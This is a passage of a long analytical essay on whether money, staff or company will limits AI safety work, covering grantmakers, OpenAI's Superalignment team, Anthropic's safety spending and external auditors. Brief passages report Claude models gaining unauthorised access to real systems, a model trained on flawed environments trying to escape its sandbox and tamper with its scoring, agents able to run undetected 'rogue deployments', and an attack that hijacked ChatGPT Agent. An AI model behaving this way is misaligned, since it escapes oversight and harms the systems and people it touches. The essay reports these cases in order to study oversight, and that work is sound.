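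Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from other donors so that it does not depend on one. Its next project may be useful, but less so than other work the funder could support. It may have found a new use for money soon after its last grant, before the funder could review it again. Or it may be waiting for a grantmaker to study its expansion plans. More grantmakers would shorten that wait and allow more frequent reviews, but would not help an organisation that needs other donors or whose next project falls below the funder's standard.

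Alexander also asked whether the jobs said to be hard to fill had an unstated requirement for experience. He had once asked Hazell why the many bright young people who wanted such jobs could not fill them. Hazell replied that the scarcer people were relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience and the ability to manage others. Alexander thought employers should state this plainly in their adverts, because otherwise thousands of people would work hard on hopeless applications.

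Coefficient Giving does hire beginners. Muehlhauser named four colleagues whom it hired during or soon after university and said they all moved a lot of money in their first 18 months. But it could hire only so many before it needed more managers. The research groups that MATS interviewed faced the same limit. Their managers can check a junior's paper before it comes out, but checking a grant recommendation may require repeating much of the investigation.

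Coefficient Giving extended its May deadline because it had too few applications, but later told unsuccessful candidates that it had received more than 1,500. One of them posted the rejection email on the forum as evidence that the shortage was imaginary. The number of applications does not show how many applicants would have done the job well. Muehlhauser said that the funder often ends a round with too few people above its bar, as far as it can tell from a limited assessment.

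Critics asked why it does not hire the next-best candidates if the alternative is to leave millions of dollars unspent. The answer was again managers' limited time. That is a good reason to reject someone who would need constant help, but a weaker reason to reject people who would make slightly worse grants without taking up more of a manager's time. Nobody outside the funder can tell which group most rejected candidates belong to, because those candidates never get to make a grant. One commenter suggested giving promising applicants small sums to distribute and offering larger budgets to those who chose well. This would develop new grantmakers and show whether the hiring bar is in the right place.

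Another reader doubted the shortage. He extrapolated from earlier counts that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and assumed there were 50 grantmakers, or one for every 28 people. If the average organisation employs ten people, each grantmaker covers about three organisations. Many of the 1,400 also work at companies that need no grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the count was too low and that the ratio left out people who might join the field if somebody funded them. Her point is reasonable, but nobody knows how many such people there are, and different guesses could justify almost any number of grantmakers.

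Funders can also examine each grant less closely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses part-time recommenders, who may spend a month or two on a round. Mowshowitz says he could not seriously investigate every promising application, despite working well beyond the required hours. A newer platform, Lightcone Commons, uses the same method for several donors at once. Mowshowitz reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that its evaluators receive 2% of the money that passes through them and the platform takes 3%. On the first round, of about $20 million, that would be at most $400,000 for evaluators and $600,000 for the platform.

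This takes little enough time that a donor with no staff can do it, and it draws on people who would not leave their jobs. It works better for existing applications than for projects that still need a founder. *What's wrong with grantmaking* also proposes saving time by judging project ideas separately from the people who might carry them out. An expert in computer security could then say which tools the field lacks without having to know who could build them.

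### Larger grants and the search for founders

Coefficient Giving's newest response to the shortage is *Project Tailwind* (2026), a public call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for teams with a strong record.

A $20 million grant would employ 22 people for three years at $300,000 per person per year. It would take 50 such grants to spend the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to give to AI work in 2026. A grantmaker who made five of them in a year would give out $100 million. Grants this large could therefore greatly reduce the shortage of grantmakers, measured by how much money they can give out. But they would increase the demand for founders and experienced staff, since an organisation of 22 with four juniors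 per supervisor needs four or five supervisors.

Muehlhauser thinks founders are scarce too, but that a funder can find more of them if its staff spend more time looking. He reports that much of Coefficient Giving's success has come from founders outside its usual circle. Such founders do not take supervisors away from existing safety teams. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence on whether there are too few founders, and no figures on how many safety organisations start or fail each year. Without such figures, a donor largely has to trust that this approach works.

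The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman plans to rely even more on outsiders. Astral Codex Ten reports that his Mathematical AI Safety Institute hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. Established mathematicians can direct their own research and supervise students, so they may ease the shortage of senior researchers faster than any fellowship. But if few of them have worked on AI, Myers's results on scientists who change subject suggest that their first projects will stay close to the mathematics they know.

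### Where money is the limit

In China, AI safety jobs seem to be scarcer than people to fill them. The ChinaTalk article describes meeting plenty of able people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time, but there were no jobs for them apart from poorly funded doctorates and a few other posts. Independent safety groups in China have almost no money, and the government's AI safety network consists of people already employed elsewhere.

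China has 539 billionaires worth a combined $2.2 trillion, and one or two of them could pay for a sizeable AI safety field. But the 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly support causes that the state already approves. In 2023, health received 37% of donations, education 25% and scientific research about 10%. Donations totaled only about $21 billion, 77% of it from companies, compared with $557 billion in the United States.

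Foreign donors cannot easily fill the gap. Another law from 2016 requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the security authorities. A researcher at the British charity ODI found that many Chinese nonprofits got 80% to 90% of their money from abroad before the law and about the same share from domestic sources a few years later. An American donor who offered a Beijing group $5 million might find that the group had no legal way to accept it. The group would then have staff but no money, and a larger donor budget would not help.

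In China, safety work can still get funding if the state or a customer wants it. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds its own models, produces about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese frontier safety research. Companies must get onto a government list before they launch an AI product, and ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes firms that charge them for help with registration. These fees pay for compliance with existing rules. A young researcher would struggle to find funding for three years of work on a danger that no regulator has yet recognised.

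It is unclear how many such researchers there are, since the newsletter's claim is based on people its author knows rather than a count. An independent field in China might run out of supervisors soon after it got money, but for now the first few million dollars would probably achieve a lot there.

US law also limits political advocacy funding by forbidding private foundations to fund candidates and severely restricting their support for lobbying. Good Ventures, through which Moskovitz and Tuna give most of their money, is a private foundation. According to Astral Codex Ten, billionaires have covered most of the obvious causes in AI safety, but some partisan groups, and especially candidates, still need small donors because they cannot take certain kinds of institutional money. A campaign that has staff ready to work but faces legal limits on who may pay them is funding-constrained even when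 total AI safety philanthropy is growing by hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

More money from individuals would not necessarily fix advocacy as a whole. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that only a handful of groups in Washington are ready to use a sudden influx of money, and that most of them share a narrow set of tactics. If new donors all give to the same few groups, the spending may alarm opponents and turn AI safety into a partisan cause. Heavy spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to avoid the subject. A small donor to a neglected campaign and a billionaire with $100 million to give could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether advocacy can use more money, and both be right. Leicht wants donors to build a wider range of organisations before the money arrives, which again requires people who know how to run them.

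### The danger of growing on one donor's money

AI safety lost a large funder in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund ended with the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The fund had been giving away part of his fortune. One forum member recalls that it had roughly doubled the money for AI safety and that many people left their jobs to start safety organisations. A few months later funding was back at its old level, but the field had many more people in it. The same person guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career choices they would not have made without the FTX money.

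In an invented example, a field of 500 people who cost $200,000 each spends $100 million in total. If a new donor doubles that spending and the field grows to 800 people, the donor's exit leaves 300 of them without funding. The harm can spread well beyond the organisations that donor supported, because an established group may lose its grant to a new one with a better application. Nobody seems to have counted how many people left AI safety after FTX failed.

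A slow expansion would have limited the damage, and the shortage of grantmakers happens to help keep expansion slow. But the shortage delays good projects as well as bad ones, and it does not prevent an organisation with a large grant from hiring too quickly. Donors can address the risk more directly by funding several years at once.

The same danger came up in November 2026, soon after Anthropic's listing, during a Funding Strategy Week on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many funders and researchers discuss their plans. Chen contributed questions he had first written for an October strategy meeting, with comments from about five people. One of them thought that a crash in AI companies' shares might not matter much for safety, because money would also be worth much less if AI progress had stalled.

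That depends on the cause of the crash. Chen gave the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival. Safety groups would then have less money, while the rival kept building more capable systems. A donor can protect a group by selling some shares as soon as the rules allow and putting three years of the group's salaries into cash before anyone leaves another job to join it.

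## Whether safety budgets inside AI companies produce safety work

The largest AI companies don't need a grantmaker to pay for safety work. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on its share prospectus. Paying $1 million to each of the roughly 1,400 people thought to work full-time on AI safety would cost about 1% of that total for one year. If such a company produces little safety work, it either lacks suitable people or has decided to use its people and chips for something else.

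### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the main technical problems in four years. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use huge amounts of compute to expand that system's work.

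This plan explains why OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" as well as offering jobs. It also invited machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to apply, so it did not expect to staff the team from the small field of AI safety alone.

The 20% of compute that OpenAI promised had no agreed meaning. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team who said that nobody had explained the calculation. Suppose the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The promise could have meant 20 units a year for four years, or 80 in total. It could also have meant only 20 units in total, either at 5 a year or at one or two a year with most arriving in the fourth year. Even 20 units a year would have been a shrinking share of OpenAI's compute if the company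 kept growing. If its compute had tripled each year, that share would have fallen from 20% in 2023 to 6.7% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025.

Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. Its compute came out of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused this team's requests. All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to him. But Leike wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

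These accounts do not quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The pledge covered any team's work on the problem, so the company could have counted compute used by other teams. A team receiving the scheduled 5 units a year would also have been far below 20. The refused requests are better evidence of what limited the work, because they don't depend on how anyone calculates the percentage. The team had about 25 people at the end, and one source said the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

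In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than they are. Twenty-five people working for ten months would amount to about 21 person-years, so one paper would be little output. But Kahn mentions the paper only as an example, and ten months is short for a project meant to last four years.

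In November 2023 Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to get compute for it. Five sources said the team's difficulty getting compute grew worse after that, while one said it had existed from the start. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI closed the team and moved its remaining members to other jobs. At least six safety researchers from other teams had also left in the preceding months.

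By then OpenAI was probably short of senior people for this kind of research, but it had helped drive at least one of them away by refusing them compute. Someone who looked only at its vacancies that summer could easily have blamed a general shortage of talent.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by promising rigorous testing. Kahn describes their plan as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to control future ones. Some of OpenAI's safety work in 2026 fits that description. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has new monitoring tools that alert its internal safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. If the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, the tools trigger an automatic pause.

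Keeping even one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time staff, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. This job is very different from Superalignment's, and a company could do it well with nobody working on how to control systems smarter than people.

### Anthropic's transfer of engineers

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The company's new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its old monitoring methods were no longer adequate for its own use of autonomous agents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from model training to security and safeguards, and product teams paused most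 new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

If the 150 engineers Anthropic transferred spent two to three months on this, they did 25 to 38 person-years of work. That is more than the Superalignment team could have done in its ten months, and Anthropic did not have to hire anyone. But the transfer was temporary, so it did not add permanent safety staff.

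It also cost much more than the engineers' pay. Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026 was about $6.6 million per employee. At that average, 150 people account for about $250 million in a quarter. The true loss was probably much smaller, since existing products kept earning money while work on new ones stopped. Still, a company with plenty of cash may hesitate to move an engineer because of what she would otherwise have built.

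Anthropic reports that fewer accounts have permanent access to customer data or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also reports that its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default and that internal services have to verify each other's identity. This work is finished, but Anthropic gives no measurements of it, such as the number of accounts that lost access or any change in how often the company's own test attackers fail.

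The effort also missed a serious weakness. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a mistake in an outside tester's setup let them reach the internet. Anthropic acknowledges that its spring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those at outside organisations. Another 150 engineers would not have prevented the incidents unless someone had asked them to check the testers' setups.

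By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could vet them. These environments are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and Anthropic trains its models partly in them. Some have flaws that let a model earn a high score without doing the task, which can teach it to cheat. Software flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each one.

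Suppose a company makes 100 environments a week, its software flags 10, and its reviewers can resolve 8 of those. The backlog grows by two a week and reaches 52 after half a year. To stop it growing, the company can increase reviewing time by 25% or make only 80 environments a week. Anthropic went further and stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Their builders used the time for testing and repairs, while other teams rebuilt the review process. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. Adding reviewers would not have been enough by itself, because some reviewers had wrongly dismissed the software's warnings as false alarms.

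Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments known to allow cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own scoring. Several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. This is a good reason to check environments carefully, but it does not show how much the month's freeze improved the models, because the experiment compared ordinary training with training on environments chosen for their flaws, not training before and after the freeze.

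### Which jobs a transfer can fill

MATS Research found in interviews that frontier AI companies separate the job of researching new safety methods from the job of building those methods into products. An engineer who makes a product less likely to give harmful answers also has to make sure it still follows instructions, writes good code and gets facts right. Nobody can study the product work outside such a company, and it takes senior engineering skills that usually require years in industry. Companies therefore rely heavily on engineers they already employ. An outsider has a better chance of getting a research job, especially with expertise in an area such as testing language models.

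Short fellowships do little to prepare people for these product jobs. MATS suggests letting fellows work together on large shared codebases. This would give them some of the practice they lack, but it would not teach them a particular company's systems, which its own engineers already know.

Transferring staff from other teams is less useful for leading research. A good engineer can restrict access to a server within weeks of changing jobs, but someone studying whether a model hides its intentions has to choose a good question and design an experiment that could answer it. OpenAI could not easily have replaced Sutskever and Leike with two managers from its product teams.

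A safety team may also lack permission to grow, even when it has enough supervisors for more staff. MATS found this at larger organisations in its interviews and attributes it to bureaucratic limits on headcount, but does not say whether any of these organisations was an AI company.

Records of refused hiring requests would help show whether a company can't find safety staff or has chosen not to add posts. A company that approves 20 safety posts and has filled 8 after a year of searching at competitive pay probably lacks candidates. If another company's safety teams ask for 20 posts, get approval for 8 and fill them within a month, managers have chosen to hire fewer people than the teams wanted. Both companies could announce 8 new safety staff, and the second would look healthier from outside because it would have no vacancies.

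### What Anthropic discloses

A company preparing to sell shares has to disclose much more than usual. But Anthropic did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research in a draft of its prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which relied on Reuters' review of the document. Anthropic did tell investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

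The public version of Anthropic's IPO filing, from October 2026, lists about 5,300 total staff, Mowshowitz reports. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Neither total separates safety from other work. Anthropic also warns that there can be "no assurance" that its efforts to reduce AI's risks will succeed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Such warnings are normal in a prospectus and don't show how large the efforts are.

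In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, according to a September 2026 blog post that Soni reports on in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Anthropic may be using Claude to make up for the shortage of safety researchers, though it acknowledges that one of its experiments with this covered only narrow failures.

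That compute cost at most roughly $540 million for half a year, or a little over $1 billion annually, if the sample week was typical. This ceiling is 6% of the full $8.95 billion, which includes compute for serving customers as well as for research, so the actual cost must be lower. Philanthropists give AI safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion a year, but that sum also pays for salaries and offices, which the compute figure leaves out.

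Anthropic counted compute that helped safety and capability equally as capability, which lowers the reported safety share. Compute is also an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise, a point Anthropic itself made, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For example, a quarter of a company's researchers could work on safety and use only 6% of its compute.

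A lot of work at AI companies serves both safety and commercial purposes. Repairing a flawed training environment can make a model both less likely to cheat and more useful to customers. Blocking outgoing traffic makes it harder for a dangerous model to escape and also protects trade secrets. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes many of its safety goals as large company-wide efforts involving people from many departments. Their time would not appear in any safety team's budget.

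The next table shows how little the best-known figures have in common.

| Commitment or report | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, over four years |
| Anthropic's transfer, spring 2026 | about 150 engineers | Security, reliability and privacy, temporarily |
| Anthropic's sample week, July 2026 | 6% | Compute for AI research, with shared work counted as capability |

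Outsiders can use published research as a rough check. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* sorts companies' research output by topic and finds that the safety share has fallen steadily at Anthropic. Its author suggests a harmless explanation, that the teams behind products such as Claude Code have begun to publish more. The share can also fall while the amount of safety work grows. If a company goes from 20 safety papers out of 25 to 40 out of 100, the safety share falls from 80% to 40% even though the number of safety papers doubles.

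### A third of the research budget

Machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2024 that a third of AI research and development budgets go to safety. Under this rule, the safety budget would grow with the total R&D budget, whereas OpenAI pledged a share of the compute it had at one date.

A hypothetical company spends $9 billion a year on research, including $540 million (6%) on safety. Raising safety's share to a third would take another $2.46 billion a year, enough to pay 2,460 people $1 million each, but the whole field has only an estimated 1,400 people. The company could instead reassign its own staff, but at a company of Anthropic's size that would mean moving almost half the workforce.

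It could also spend most of the money on compute. If safety compute rose from 6% of the total to a third and the number of safety researchers stayed the same, each researcher would have about 5.6 times as much. Under the earlier formula, with a compute weight of 0.3, output would rise by 33% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 67% if it is 1. Doubling the staff as well would multiply output by about 2.5 and 2.7, respectively. A team in Superalignment's position, with researchers already waiting for chips, would probably gain more from compute alone.

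A company could comply with a one-third threshold for safety research without changing its work, by counting research that also serves capability as safety. Suppose that out of every 100 units of research compute, 6 serve only safety, 30 serve safety and capability equally, and 64 serve only capability. The safety share is 6% under Anthropic's way of counting, but 36% if the shared work counts as safety.

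A company can also raise the safety share by changing the total. If it reclassified 82 of its 94 other units as product development, only 18 units of research would remain, and the 6 for safety would be a third of them. Slowing down can also raise the share. Halving the 94 units would raise it from 6% to 11% without any more safety research, although slower capability research might itself reduce the danger.

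The rule would be harder to evade if companies reported shared work separately and kept the same definition of the total from year to year. They would also need to list what the safety money produced, since a full third could still go to work that nobody uses. Someone outside the company would have to check the figures, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists this among the planned tasks for embedded evaluators.

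### Too few people or too little will

The MATS interviews, Anthropic's overloaded review system, and Anthropic's statement to investors about competition for skilled researchers all support the view that AI companies lack qualified people. A company that raised its safety budget would still need years to train someone with Leike's experience, unless it hired such a person from another safety team.

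But a company also decides what its skilled people work on and how much work needs checking. Anthropic found 150 engineers for security when it treated security as urgent, and OpenAI refused chips to researchers it already employed. A shortage of reviewers results partly from how fast the company builds things that need review, as Anthropic's month-long freeze showed.

Companies would reply that they aren't free to slow down. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic described frequent model releases as necessary to remain competitive, and it expected a lack of compute to be the main limit on meeting demand for AI. A safety team that asks for chips is therefore competing with paying customers as well as other researchers. This makes refusals easier to understand, but giving safety low priority is still the company's choice.

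People who follow Anthropic closely disagree about its priorities. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin pointed to Anthropic's heavy spending on compute to speed up AI research and its decision to drop a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks. Amodei answered with examples including delaying Mythos, filtering biology requests very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices. According to the public prospectus, Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

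A company that delays a model and accepts the lost revenue cares about more than revenue. But it can do this for months without giving its safety researchers more chips or staff, so the delays are weak evidence of how it would treat a team like Superalignment. In security and product engineering, where companies can move their own staff, a lack of will seems more likely to limit safety work than a shortage of people. For research that needs experienced leaders, the shortage is probably real, and a company makes it worse if it hires such leaders and then denies them the resources they need.

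## Whether money for external auditors and public testers produces audits

Anthropic decides for itself which of its computing counts as safety research, and outsiders rely mainly on anonymous sources for what OpenAI's Superalignment team received. Until somebody independent checks such claims, regulators and customers have to trust the companies. Donors and investors promised external evaluators large new sums in 2026. The number of audits this money buys depends on how many qualified people the evaluators can hire and on what the companies let them see and publish.

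### What an audit requires

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an auditor's job as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and comparing the developer's systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It includes models that a company uses only internally, because they can do harm before any customer gets access.

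Few people could do every part of an audit. Somebody who can test a model's hacking skills may not know how to judge whether a board takes warnings seriously. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest that small organisations subcontract or form consortia to cover all these areas. Tests for national security dangers can also require staff with government clearance.

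The proposal distinguishes four levels of audit assurance. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, they see more confidential information and examine risks across the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so a donor who wants those has to pay for research first.

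Audits also go out of date, because a company can change a model or the software around it at any time. A correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. The proposal therefore combines periodic deep assessments with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major changes, which means auditors have to keep returning to companies they have already assessed.

Some of the costs have little to do with salaries. Harder tests use more compute, and some require buying information about unpublished software flaws. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, describes a request for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious flaws of this kind. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws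 would cost $1 million to $2 million before he paid any staff.

Brundage and colleagues propose increasing the supply of auditors through an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialties. A computer security expert could then qualify for one part of an audit without learning the rest. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards and could revoke accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American accountants. But existing auditors are the people best able to examine new ones, so the programme would at first take time away from audits.

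Several contributors to the proposal work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits. But they acknowledge the danger of expanding too quickly and warn that auditing could become box-ticking.

### METR's money, staff and reports

METR, a nonprofit that refuses donations from AI companies, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because the commitments may be paid over several years, while the 2024 figure comes from a tax return for a single year. METR may also raise more money before it has spent these commitments.

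The next table shows how much the comparison depends on the period the $71 million has to cover. It assumes a total cost of $500,000 a year for each member of staff. METR advertised a research post in March 2026 at $285,548 to $503,116, according to a job-board copy of *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), and an employer also pays for benefits, offices and equipment.

| Years the $71 million covers | Money per year | Compared with 2024 contributions | Staff it would pay for |
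|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $71 million | 5.2 times | 142 |
| 2 | $35.5 million | 2.6 times | 71 |
| 3 | $23.7 million | 1.7 times | 47 |
| 5 | $14.2 million | 1.0 times | 28 |

METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October. Over three years, the commitments would pay for roughly the people it already employs. METR would have to almost triple in size to spend them in one year.

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite raising a lot of money, and that the problem was talent. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* relays the interview and puts the staff at about 35 at the time. The interview took place before METR announced the $71 million. In October METR still had fewer than 50 staff, so it had added at most about 14 people, or 40%.

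The advert weakly supports Barnes. METR posted it on 10 March, and the job board still listed it on 12 June. A job that pays up to half a million dollars and stays open for three months suggests that higher pay attracts few extra candidates. But METR may have been using one advert to hire several people, or rejecting candidates whom another employer would have taken.

It also matters where METR's recruits come from. Someone involved in its hiring said on an online forum that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic replied that about half the people on the staff list had been around the field for four to eight years, either working on projects or looking for them. Both could be right, because people looking for projects had no full-time safety jobs to leave. If so, METR has taken few people from other safety jobs, and some of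 its growth has added people to the field.

METR's output has become more ambitious. The main result in METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) was a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. By February 2026, METR was redesigning that kind of study, partly because programmers had begun to run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to time each task (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026).

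METR then took on a much larger project, its first Frontier Risk Report. It tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and studied confidential information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, which is that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing. METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI at work.

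In August METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for which it took no payment from OpenAI. A later report examined how much AI systems were speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

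Three large investigations in well under a year is a lot for so small a staff. But the new money can have contributed little to the first one. METR ran its survey from February to April and had published the Frontier Risk Report by June, when many of the commitments were still arriving and new recruits would barely have started. The companies' decision to open their internal models probably mattered more. Only METR's work in 2027 and 2028 will show whether the $71 million produces additional audits.

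### Evaluators with investors

Vals AI has grown much faster than METR. CNBC reports that the for-profit company went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. At $500,000 per person a year, that money would pay 30 people for about 2.7 years.

An evaluator can therefore find staff quickly, at least for some kinds of work. Vals AI measures how well models perform tasks from particular industries, so it can recruit software engineers and people from those industries, and it can test any model on sale. Judging whether a company's monitoring would catch a deceptive model requires rarer skills and the company's cooperation. The funding round also came too late to explain hiring earlier in the year, so the growth in staff is poor evidence of what $40 million buys.

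Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether AI models scheme (covertly pursue goals their developers do not want), seems to have run short of money before it ran short of suitable candidates. Apollo Research (2024) reported that it had hired five people in six months, that its preferred candidates had accepted every offer, and that applicants were becoming more senior. But it was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million each on a recurring basis, and fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time.

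In January 2026 Apollo began turning itself into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo said that demand for its work was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised a first investment round of undisclosed size, mainly to build products that monitor AI agents.

Apollo publishes a dated list of the models it has assessed, so its output is unusually easy to count. The next table leaves out Claude Opus 4.6, for which Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

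| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2024 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| January to 9 July 2026 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The count comes from Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, with models that Apollo assessed together counted as one assessment. Five assessments in just over six months is faster than seven in a year, but the numbers are too small to show that the investment helped. They also depend on how often companies release models and ask for a test. If Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6 because it lacked enough evidence, it did what an auditor should do, even though doing so lowers the count.

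Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that Apollo now gives evaluations lower priority than research on how scheming arises, because tests of today's models cannot reveal what the next generation will do. Apollo was also hiring for a monitoring product called Watcher, planned to expand its San Francisco office from three people to more than ten, and was about to open another office in Washington. These may all be good uses of money, but someone who invested in Apollo to get more audits could see its staff grow while the number of audits hardly changed.

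### Public testers

Governments also have their own testers. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the two agencies with practical improvements, including work on safeguards against biological misuse.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, shows what a small team with the right mix of skills can achieve. The team found two security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the systems the agent had access to and impersonate the user on websites. A team with only conventional security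 experts, or one that had to stop after its first analysis, might have reported that the product was safe.

CAISI seems to have little money for such work. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions $10 million. If that is a year's budget, it would pay for 20 people at $500,000 each, with nothing left for compute. Public employers usually have fixed pay scales, so they cannot easily match a nonprofit that offers up to $503,116. But they can offer access to classified information and a direct role in national security, so they may still hire good people at lower pay.

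More staff would not give external auditors and public testers more time with a model. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that CAISI, METR and Apollo lack the time and model access that rigorous tests require. The public testers in these agreements also have no power over a release. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Hashim objected in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that no developer should decide whether its own model is safe enough.

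The European Union's AI Act is binding, but enforcing it also takes experts. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that governments are struggling to provide the technical expertise and costly institutions that AI agents require. The Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office in Brussels, which could spread scarce experts thinly. If each of the 27 member states hired five people able to assess AI agents, they would need 135 in total, not counting the AI Office's own staff.

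The EU has already postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. It presented the change as a simplification. Assessors will have more time to prepare, as the notified bodies did when the EU postponed its medical device deadlines.

### New demand for auditors

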